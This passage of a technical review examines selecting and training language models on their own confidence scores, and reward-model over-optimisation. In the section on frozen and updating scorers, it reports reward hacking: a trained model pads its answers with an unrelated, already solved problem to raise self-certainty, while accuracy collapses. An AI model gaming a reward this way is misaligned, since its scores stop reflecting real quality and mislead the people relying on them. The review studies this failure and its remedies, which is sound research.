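Without selection, late reasoning rarely turns a correct answer into a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sampled eight solutions to each of 367 maths problems from a 1.5B model, and only 3.4% of the solutions had a correct answer early on and a wrong one at the end. For late selection to do harm, it would have to make such losses more common or prevent the model from correcting its mistakes.

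The second possibility is plausible, because a model often becomes less confident when it stops to check its work. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* reports that confidence at words such as "Wait" fell 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations below the solution's average, then recovered over about 50 tokens. Selecting the most confident step would tend to reject these checks. Losing them should matter more late in a solution, when there is more to check.

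Suppose that 10% of candidate steps are checks, and that confidence scores for checks and other steps are normally distributed with the same spread, but average one standard deviation lower for checks. Picking the more confident of two candidates would lower the share of checks among the chosen steps to 5.3%, and picking the most confident of 16 would lower it to 1.4%.

The real penalty is probably smaller, because all candidates for a step have the same self-certainty at their first token. Only the uncertainty after an opening "Wait" can count against the check.

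### Whether hesitation helps

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, make the best case that checks are valuable. They cut off wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models at various points and had the models continue with or without a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" Adding doubt corrected around 15% of the wrong solutions. Its advantage was larger late in a solution, because models continuing without it from the 90% point almost never corrected their mistakes. However, the experiment included only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often doubt might lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

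Removing expressions of doubt also lowered accuracy. Blocking nine words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" reduced two reasoning models' scores by around 10%. Kim and colleagues also trained models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written when told not to express doubt. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32B reasoning model and from 50.0% to 30.0% for a 7B one.

Many checks are unnecessary, though. Kim and colleagues found that when a reasoning model questioned its work without having met an obvious error, the solution was wrong only 24.4% of the time. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that when a model wrote "Wait" despite giving it a low probability, the passage that followed often just confirmed earlier work. Blocking only those low-probability cases shortened the output without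 lowering accuracy. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that blocking words like "Wait" often improved performance, though less consistently in mathematics. Rejecting hesitant steps may therefore remove mostly redundant ones.

The closest comparison of early and late confidence comes from Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They compared a model's internal activity when it stated high and low confidence in an answer, and used the difference to push the model towards confidence as it wrote, which shortened its solutions. They applied the push either from the start or only after 5,000 tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2026.

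| Model | No push | From the start | After 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 80.8 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.7 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 63.3 | 60.8 | 58.3 |

Pushing from the start lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points for the three models. With the delay, the changes were −0.7, +0.4 and −0.7 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes a model commit too soon at the steps where backtracking is most useful. If so, the harm comes from the early steps, whereas the third explanation requires it to come from the late ones.

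The differences are small, and Olmo's drop on AIME is six solutions out of 120. Delaying the push also means there is less of it overall, and almost none on easy questions that take under 5,000 tokens. But the AIME solutions averaged more than 12,000 tokens without the push, so the delayed push still affected a large part of them, and for two of the three models it lowered AIME accuracy less than the undelayed push did.

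A more direct problem is that ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely check their work. Kim and colleagues found that six models without specialised reasoning training, including three from the Qwen2.5 family that Legrand and colleagues used, took a wrong path, corrected themselves and reached the right answer in less than 1% of solutions. If the 3B Qwen model behaves similarly, removing every successful correction would lower its score by less than one percentage point. The loss of checking is therefore unlikely to explain a noticeable fall in the Danish experiment, though it could matter a great deal for a model trained to reason at length.

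### When confidence gets the order wrong

Selection might also remove a hard but necessary step. The clearest evidence comes from masked diffusion models, which start with every position of the answer blank and can fill them in any order. The usual method fills the position where the model is most confident, then recalculates. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) shows that this order can conflict with the order in which a problem has to be solved.

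In 3,456 + 2,544, the first digits add up to 5, and the next column (4 + 5) doesn't appear to produce a carry. But the units produce one, which travels through the tens and hundreds and makes the first digit 6. A model that fills in the first digit before the others may confidently write 5. Kim and No saw this type of error in small models and in LLaDA-8B, a large diffusion model. On 200 additions with carries that travel through 28 columns, LLaDA-8B got 8.5% wrong when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about, and none wrong when it worked from right to left.

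They also trained small models to mark which cells of a maze lie on the route from start to goal. Inside a long corridor, a cell on the route looks much like one on a dead end. Ruling out the dead ends first and working inwards is safer. The table shows the share of mazes solved when the route contained a corridor of at least 60 cells.

| Training method | Most confident cells first | Dead ends first |
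|---|---|---|
| Random masking (ordinary training) | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| PAPL | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| PUMA | 0.675 | 0.985 |

PAPL and PUMA both match training to confidence-first filling. PAPL gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and PUMA trains on partial answers in which the positions the model is most confident about are already filled. Both made the failure much worse, but the models could still solve nearly every maze when they filled the cells in a better order. Following confidence can also help. PUMA raised the share of correctly filled Sudoku cells from 62.9% to 75.3%, and on mazes with somewhat shorter corridors, the ordinary model did slightly better when it filled the cells it was most confident about first.

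For left-to-right text, the relevant comparison is between 0.930 and 1.000, because Legrand and colleagues changed only how steps were selected and did no training. A left-to-right model also can't skip a difficult token and come back to it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Flexibility Trap* that diffusion models use their flexible ordering to avoid uncertain tokens that matter for exploring different solutions. Giving up that flexibility and using a standard training method was enough to get effective reasoning.

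A left-to-right model can still present its ideas in any order, however. One candidate step may state a result straight away, while another begins the case analysis needed to establish it. If the first scores higher, selection puts the result before the analysis, much as the diffusion model writes the first digit before working out the carry. The left-to-right model can correct the result later, but a diffusion model using ordinary confidence-first filling doesn't change a digit once it has written it.

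The timing again fits the third explanation poorly. In the additions with the longest carries, half of the wrong digits that the ordinarily trained model wrote in place of a carried result came within about the first 10 of 33 filling steps. After PUMA training, half came within the first three. Selecting by confidence did harm near the start, where Legrand and colleagues found selection most useful.

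## Comparison with over-optimised reward models

Researchers had already found an inverted U when selecting on reward model scores, with true quality rising and then falling as selection got harder. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between responses to predict which one people would prefer, and developers use its score to select responses or to train language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their scale for selection pressure can also be used to estimate how much pressure step-level selection applies.

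### The laws for reward models

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses for a proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

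They measured selection pressure as the KL divergence between the responses that come out of selection and the responses the model would ordinarily produce. This is a different comparison from the one in self-certainty, and zero nats means that selection has changed nothing. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

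Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In both formulas, α controls the early gain and β the later loss, and their values depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

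Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula describes average scores, and scores on single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response selected from 10 answered "a sponge" and had a gold score of 0.48. The one selected from 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, but the one selected from 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

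Like the proof for equal noise, their analysis shows that independent, normally distributed noise can't make true quality fall. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one:

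achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the selection pressure in nats. Once K reaches roughly log M, the proxy has no more information to offer, and harder selection risks over-optimisation.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the peak, meaning the highest average gold score reached with pools of up to 8,192 responses. With error-free labels, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. Under either fit, the peak rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The new law describes the height of the peak but not how the gold score falls beyond it.

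Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls.

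### Step-level selection in nats

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Suppose that all possible responses are ranked by score from 0 to 1. An ordinary response is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n is n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as an ordinary response to have rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

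Choosing one of 16 candidates therefore gives a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the original model. The divergences from successive choices add up, because the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. *CoDe* (2025) uses this sum for image generators that select at several stages. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an upper bound of 27.7 nats for a language model that chooses among 16 candidates for each short block of text.

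Legrand and colleagues don't report selection pressure, so the figures in the table below are estimates from applying the formula to their settings, assuming that candidates are independent and that there are no duplicates or ties. The last column gives the number of complete answers best-of-N would have to choose from to exert the same pressure.

| Candidates per step | Selected steps | Pressure (nats) | Equivalent N |
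|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 | 5.5 | 670 |
| 16 | 5 | 9.2 | 26,000 |
| 16 | 10 | 18.4 | 250 million |
| 8 | 10 | 12.0 | 460,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 18 |

Accuracy in the Danish experiment peaked when selection covered one to five steps, or 1.8 to 9.2 nats of selection pressure. Gao and colleagues tested their formula over about the same range. Selecting at every step of a ten-step solution goes far beyond that range, and a solution that used all 40 steps would reach 73 nats. Step-level selection needs few samples to reach such pressures, since ten choices among 16 candidates require only 160 sampled steps.

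These figures are upper limits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula can overstate the divergence, and that it is nearly exact only when the same output is unlikely to come up twice. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are used. Some reasoning steps are headings or stock phrases that could easily appear several times among 16 candidates, and choosing among those produces a divergence of less than 1.84 nats.

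A bigger problem is that a nat of KL divergence doesn't always have the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise and fall in quality, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Some changes to the output, such as choosing between two wordings of the same calculation, increase the divergence without affecting quality. If late steps mostly offer such choices, the divergence they add may do little harm.

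The main experiments can be used for a rough check. If the best-of-n law applied to accuracy, the peak came at three selected steps and every solution had ten steps, selecting at every step would achieve 83% of the maximum gain with two candidates, 99% with four, 77% with eight and 32% with 16. Accuracy would then drop between four and eight candidates, but Legrand and colleagues report that it tended to rise with more candidates.

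Moving the peak to five steps removes most of this conflict, because four and eight candidates would then do about equally well. But selecting at every step with 16 candidates would still keep 83% of the maximum gain. If the maximum gain were ten points, the decline would be less than two points, too small to detect with 100 problems. The reward-model law therefore makes some decline plausible, but it doesn't imply a large one.

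### One turning point or several

A single peak would make it easier to guess the results at the untested settings between 6 and 40 selected steps. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets harder. It could therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and its peak the "hacking threshold".

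The theorem places conditions on the selection method, all of which best-of-n meets. It asks only that true quality be bounded and not negative, and the fuller version in the appendix adds no condition on how quality varies with the proxy's ranking. That isn't enough, as a constructed example shows. Let quality be 1 for responses ranked between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.998 and 0.9995, and 0 for all others. The chance that the best of n ranks below u is uⁿ, so

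expected quality = 0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ + 0.9995ⁿ − 0.998ⁿ

| n | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

As the number of candidates grows, the quality of the selected response falls, rises and then falls again. With a few candidates, selection moves past the good responses in the middle of the score range. With hundreds, it reaches the good responses near the top, and with thousands it goes past those too.

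The proof wrongly applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion still holds for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy's rank rises. The earlier example with 2% degenerate answers meets this condition, because answers go from ordinary errors to correct to degenerate as rank rises. It is unknown whether real reasoning steps meet it. The theorem is also about the number of candidates, so even a corrected version wouldn't show what happens as the number of selected steps grows.

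### Hedging against a misleading score

Khalaf and colleagues also tested ways to limit the damage. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the true score equal to the proxy score except at the top, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. If this reversal affects only the top 5% of proxy scores, the highest proxy score among 16 responses is in that range 56% of the time, rising to 92% among 50 responses.

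Their main remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. When the flaw was in the top 5%, the best λ gave an expected true score 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once the pool reached about 50 responses.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Varying the average number of candidates gives almost the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence.

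The HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It searches for the point where slightly harder selection would neither raise nor lower expected quality. In the constructed example, that condition also holds near n = 11, at the bottom of a dip where quality is only about 0.02, so the algorithm could return a very poor setting. Comparing accuracy across a range of settings avoids this problem. For mathematics, the comparison needs only some problems with known answers, which could also be used to tune λ for step-level selection.

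Khalaf and colleagues also tried all three methods with small proxy reward models trained on labels from a larger one. A well-chosen setting kept true quality near its peak in cases where it rose and then fell. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give guarantees for the case where nobody knows where the proxy is wrong. Let true quality lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the proxy's typical error on ordinary responses (the square root of its mean squared error). Ignoring constant factors, best-of-N falls short of a good reference policy by at most

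C · log(1/ε) / N + ε · √N

where C is larger when the model rarely produces the responses that the reference policy favours. The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because selecting from N responses can make any one of them up to N times as likely. Selection can therefore concentrate on exactly the responses that the proxy gets most wrong. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss really does grow this way.

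Their framework allows scores that come from the generating model itself, but the guarantee is very weak for self-certainty. Suppose that half the candidates are correct and that correct ones score 0.4 standard deviations higher, as estimated earlier. Even if the score is converted as well as possible into a probability of being correct, ε is about 0.49. The second term then exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, with only five candidates. Step-level selection weakens the guarantee further, since three choices among 16 can make a particular sequence of steps up to 4,096 times as likely. The bound covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, so accuracy need not fall. With equal normal noise, the same weak score would improve accuracy at every pool size.

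Huang and colleagues' alternative gives each response a weight that rises linearly with its score above a cut-off and is zero below it. Very high scores therefore count for less than under an exponential rule. The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the pool grows. On GSM8K with a general-purpose reward model, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N, but levelled off with their method. The method still needs a suitable setting for how cautious the selection is.

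### Extreme scores

Limiting the KL divergence is a common safeguard when developers train on a reward model, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when it can fail. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can reach an enormous average score by producing a few extreme responses, with almost no increase in KL divergence or true quality. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, optimising the proxy under an ever weaker KL penalty keeps raising true quality, provided that quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit.

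Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for high-scoring text, they found only strings that the language model would almost never write. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They therefore suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from a dependence between error and quality.

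Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can undermine selection. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and only responses of middling quality have noisy scores. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky noise, and the benefit of selecting on the score disappears as selection gets stricter. Short steps such as headings could have the same effect in step-level selection, because they are rarely wrong but seldom useful, and their scores vary more than those of longer steps.

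Legrand and colleagues don't report how the self-certainty of candidate steps is distributed. The formula has no upper limit, but a model's logits usually stay within a limited range, so unbounded scores are unlikely. Mixing short and long steps could still make very high scores more common than under a normal distribution.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on responses that the gold model had judged. Those proxies should be most reliable on similar responses, and the KL divergence gives some idea of how far selection has moved away from them. Self-certainty is a by-product of learning to predict text, and nobody fitted it to a set of judged answers. It is therefore less clear how the score's reliability changes with distance from the model's ordinary output. Even on ordinary samples, the score is a weak guide to correctness.

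The law proposed by Aouad and colleagues shows how much this matters. Their upper bound for the gain is

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A score trained on no comparisons has M = 0, which makes the bound zero. Selecting on self-certainty nevertheless raises accuracy, so the model must have learned something about correctness from its other training. The bound assumes that comparisons are the only source of such information, so it can't be used to estimate how many nats of selection self-certainty can support.

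The second major difference is that the model scoring the steps also writes them. A false belief can lead it to write a wrong step and then be confident in it. A separate reward model may make different mistakes, although one trained on similar text could share some of them.

In step-level selection, each chosen step also changes how likely the later candidates are and how they score, whereas in best-of-n, choosing one complete answer has no effect on the others or their scores. Repetition could therefore build up from step to step, and accuracy could fall faster than we would expect from the number of nats. But a good opening could improve every later candidate, including those that selection rejects.

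A model that selects on its own self-certainty both generates and scores the answers, so making it larger changes both roles at once. Gao and colleagues varied the two separately. With the proxy held fixed, generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, while larger proxies reached higher gold scores. These results therefore don't show whether the accuracy of a larger model selecting on self-certainty would peak later than that of the 3B Qwen model.

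## What happens when confidence becomes the training target

Selection does not change a model's weights, but developers can also train a model to be more confident. Zhao and colleagues did this with Intuitor, a reinforcement-learning method that uses questions without their correct answers and rewards only self-certainty. Other groups have since run similar training, and in most of their runs accuracy rose and then fell, sometimes to zero.

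### How the update works

Intuitor uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares answers to the same question. Each update has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question in a batch. In the main runs, this meant seven answers to each of 128 questions.
2. Score each answer by its self-certainty.
3. Subtract the group's average score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
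4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens of an answer become more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.
5. Keep the change small by capping how far each update can move the probabilities and by penalising KL divergence from the original model.

If three answers score 17.2, 17.5 and 18.1, their advantages are −0.87, −0.22 and 1.09. Scores of 17.52, 17.55 and 17.61 would give the same advantages, so small gaps between scores change the model as much as large ones.

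GRPO usually rewards correct answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group. When the reward is self-certainty instead, one answer almost always scores highest, so the model also learns from groups in which the most confident answer is wrong.

### The case for Intuitor

Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen2.5 base model on 7,500 MATH problems, once with Intuitor and once with ordinary GRPO, which used the correct answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

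| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor came close to GRPO on mathematics and did better on programming, which was not in either run's training data. With 7B and 14B models, it matched or slightly beat GRPO on MATH500.

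Much of the early gain may come from better formatting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained the same 3B model on self-certainty and counted its correct answers on MATH500 with and without regard to format. After 20 updates, the number that were both correct and properly formatted had risen from 260 to 288. The number of correct answers in any format had barely changed, going from 291 to 289. After 40 updates it was 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but that is the number of wrong answers.)

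In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, entropy minimisation, which rewards low entropy instead of high self-certainty, did worse than Intuitor. A 1.5B model trained with it soon wrote the same character whatever the prompt. A 3B model peaked at about the same level as with Intuitor but then declined steadily over two passes through the data, while the Intuitor run stayed near its peak.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 17,000 problems with five internal rewards. Self-certainty and agreement with the majority answer held up longest. Two entropy rewards led to repetition, and rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short.

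Self-certainty doesn't always outperform other confidence measures. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 80 updates on token-level entropy raised Qwen3-4B's MATH500 accuracy from 59.1% to 78.8%, while self-certainty lowered it to 52.2%. Some of the entropy gain probably came from shorter answers. MATH500 answers had a 3,072-token limit, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer but kept checking it until it reached the limit. On AIME problems, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, entropy training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.0% to 30.8%.

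### A frozen scorer and one that updates

Intuitor computes its reward with the current model, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a frozen scorer, a copy of the original model that rated all the answers. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to exploit the frozen scorer by adding a second, already solved problem after its answer, which raised the average self-certainty. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable with the updating scorer.

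The Intuitor paper concludes that a scorer that updates during training prevents this kind of exploitation, but one of its runs suggests otherwise. Before any training, the 7B model already tended to answer a question and then go on to an unrelated one. Training it with Intuitor under the original settings made this worse, even though the scorer was updating. The researchers got stable training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and sampling more answers per question.

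A third experiment maximised self-certainty directly, so training could raise the score by changing the model's probabilities. Accuracy improved briefly and then collapsed. By contrast, Intuitor uses the score only to determine which sampled answers to reinforce.

### Rising confidence and falling accuracy

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, published in October 2026, reports a run that trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.43% to zero.

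The validation set had almost 5,000 problems, and even a weak model should solve a few of them. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. The paper doesn't report how many answers were unfinished. The damage varied between experiments. In a separate comparison, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

To see which tokens were responsible, the researchers sorted each answer's tokens by self-certainty and rewarded the average of one band at a time. When they rewarded the most certain tenth, accuracy rose quickly and then fell steeply. Rewarding a middle band produced a high peak. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, and accuracy ended at about 60%. This makes sense if the most certain tokens are mainly routine ones, such as the second half of a word, because a model can easily produce more of those without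 reasoning any better.

In one example, further training led to a wrong answer that was still readable and had higher self-certainty than the earlier correct one. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284 (the divisors smaller than 284), and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that result. The first sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 71 + 142 = 220, and the proper divisors of 220 add up to 284. Intuitor's best checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at update 20, solved it. The final checkpoint calculated 284 ÷ 2 = 142 and later wrote 2 × 142 = 284 while checking its list, but still left out 142. It got 78 for the first sum and continued from there. Its average self-certainty was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the correct solution.

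The extra checking also made the answer longer, at 3,641 tokens compared with 2,691. The limit during training was 3,072 tokens, so the answer would have been cut off even if it had been correct.

### What the theorem proves

The paper also proves that training on self-certainty can take accuracy from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The proof uses a constructed model that writes two tokens, and only the first determines whether the answer is correct. At the start, the model writes one wrong first token 80% of the time, the correct one 19% of the time and another wrong one 1% of the time. Self-certainty at the second token is 0 after the most common first token, 2 after the correct one and 4 after the rarest, so the rarest gets the highest reward.

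Training changes the relative weights of the three openings to

0.80 : 0.19·e^θ : 0.01·e^(2θ)

where θ starts at zero and grows without limit. The first wrong opening is the most probable until θ reaches 1.44. The correct one then leads until 2.94, after which the rare wrong one takes over. If the model always writes its most probable opening, accuracy therefore goes from 0 to 1 to 0. If it samples, the chance of a correct answer rises from 19% to a peak of 51.5% and then falls towards zero. Expected self-certainty keeps rising throughout the fall.

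The theorem shows that such a case exists, but not how common collapse is in real training. The example has one question, one adjustable parameter, fixed second-token probabilities and no KL penalty. It also assumes that a wrong answer has the highest confidence score. If the correct opening had the highest score, the same training would raise accuracy to 100%.

He and colleagues prove that a model trained on majority votes ends up always giving the majority answer, right or wrong, if that answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable. They say that all internal rewards make already probable answers more probable, but they exclude self-certainty from their proof because a more probable answer doesn't always have higher self-certainty.

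### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation for the disagreement over Intuitor is that some runs trained for more updates. Zhao and colleagues used 58 updates in their main runs with the smaller models, while the Qwen3-1.7B run that collapsed used 115. Each run covered the MATH training set once, but the one that collapsed used smaller batches, so it made more updates.

The learning rate schedule makes the difference between the two runs larger than their update counts alone would. In both runs, the learning rate rose to a peak over the first tenth of training and then fell along a cosine curve. If both curves ended at zero, the learning rates in the 58-update run add up to about the same total as those in the first 36 updates of the longer run. In the October 2026 experiments, Qwen3-1.7B usually performed best after 20 to 30 updates, so a 58-update run on that model might have ended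 soon after that point, before most of the damage. This estimate uses the peak learning rate in the appendix by Zhao and colleagues, which is a tenth of the one implied by their main text.

The results from Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of training on self-certainty also depends on the model. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 (%) after this training.

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
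|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The model specialised in mathematics was still improving after 80 updates, while the instruction-tuned model and Qwen3-4B declined from the start. He et al. saw similarly large differences between models when they trained on majority votes. With the same aggressive settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates.

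Zhao and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-3B model as Zhang and colleagues, on the same problems and with the same number of questions per batch. Their model reached 61.2% after 58 updates, compared with 49.6% after 60 for Zhang and colleagues, so neither run length nor the choice of model explains the result in the first row.

Differences in training settings may account for this. Zhao and colleagues found that training the 7B model was stable at one learning rate, but performance declined at three times that rate. They also instructed the 3B model to stop as soon as it had given its boxed answer, which would have discouraged it from adding a second, easier problem to raise its score. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues print lacks this instruction. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

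### Remedies

Selective internal feedback, the method proposed in the October 2026 paper, makes the reward harder to earn. It sorts each answer's tokens by self-certainty and takes ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the most certain to the least. One answer beats another if it has higher average self-certainty in at least eight windows, so a very high score on routine tokens is not enough. In a group of eight answers, an answer must beat at least six of the other seven to earn a reward of 1; otherwise it gets 0. The method also excludes answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups in which all the rewards are equal.

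The table compares the best and final checkpoints by average accuracy (%) over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 26.89 | 26.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 39.09 | 39.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 46.61 | 45.29 |

Two of the models still decline slightly. Accuracy on the training questions fell more, from 75.20% midway through training to 71.09% at the end, but this was much less than Intuitor's drop from 68.55% to 24.61%. The learning rate was close to zero by the end of these 115-update runs, so the final checkpoints don't show whether the method would avoid collapse in much longer training. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on internal rewards collapsed after about 1,000 updates even with the most stable settings they found.

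Simpler fixes did little in single runs on Qwen3-1.7B. Randomly discarding 40% of the answers before each update gave a final accuracy of 15.14%, and discarding 10% gave 0%. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most confident answers in each group and 0 to the rest raised peak accuracy to 75.89%, but final accuracy was still only 6.14%.

The contribution of the ten windows is less clear. A version that compared answers by their overall average, but kept the requirement to beat three-quarters of the others, scored 46.75% over five benchmarks, against 47.24% for the full method. That test lasted only 40 updates, so it provides little evidence about preventing a later collapse.

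Training on very few questions also helped prevent collapse. He et al. rewarded majority answers for 600 updates and saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but models trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 questions moved the model only 0.057 nats from where it started. Accuracy on other problems improved even when the majority answer was wrong for nearly all 32 questions, so the gain can't have come from learning those answers.

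Another option is to use confidence only at the start. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model with Intuitor for one pass through the data, then with correct answers for a second. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% when both passes used correct answers. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) propose combining several internal rewards in a method they call collapse-free. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* cites their work but doesn't compare the two methods.

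### From training back to selection

Training on self-certainty changes a model's weights, which affects both the answers it writes and the scores it gives them. The same text can therefore score higher after training. The rise from 55.03 to 61.54 doesn't show that the original model would have scored the later, worse answers higher. Selecting among a model's answers leaves its weights unchanged, so a higher score always comes from different text.

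The frozen-scorer experiment is closer to selection because its scores also came from a fixed model. It shows that text with high self-certainty under the original model can be useless. However, the trained model learned to write such text often, while selection can only choose from what the original model produces. For the 7B model, those outputs would include answers followed by an unrelated problem, so best-of-N selection might favour them. The step-level selection used by Legrand and colleagues avoids this particular failure because it stops at the first valid final answer.

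The constructed example from the theorem applies to selection as well. If a system samples n answers from the untrained two-token model and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty, the answer is correct with probability

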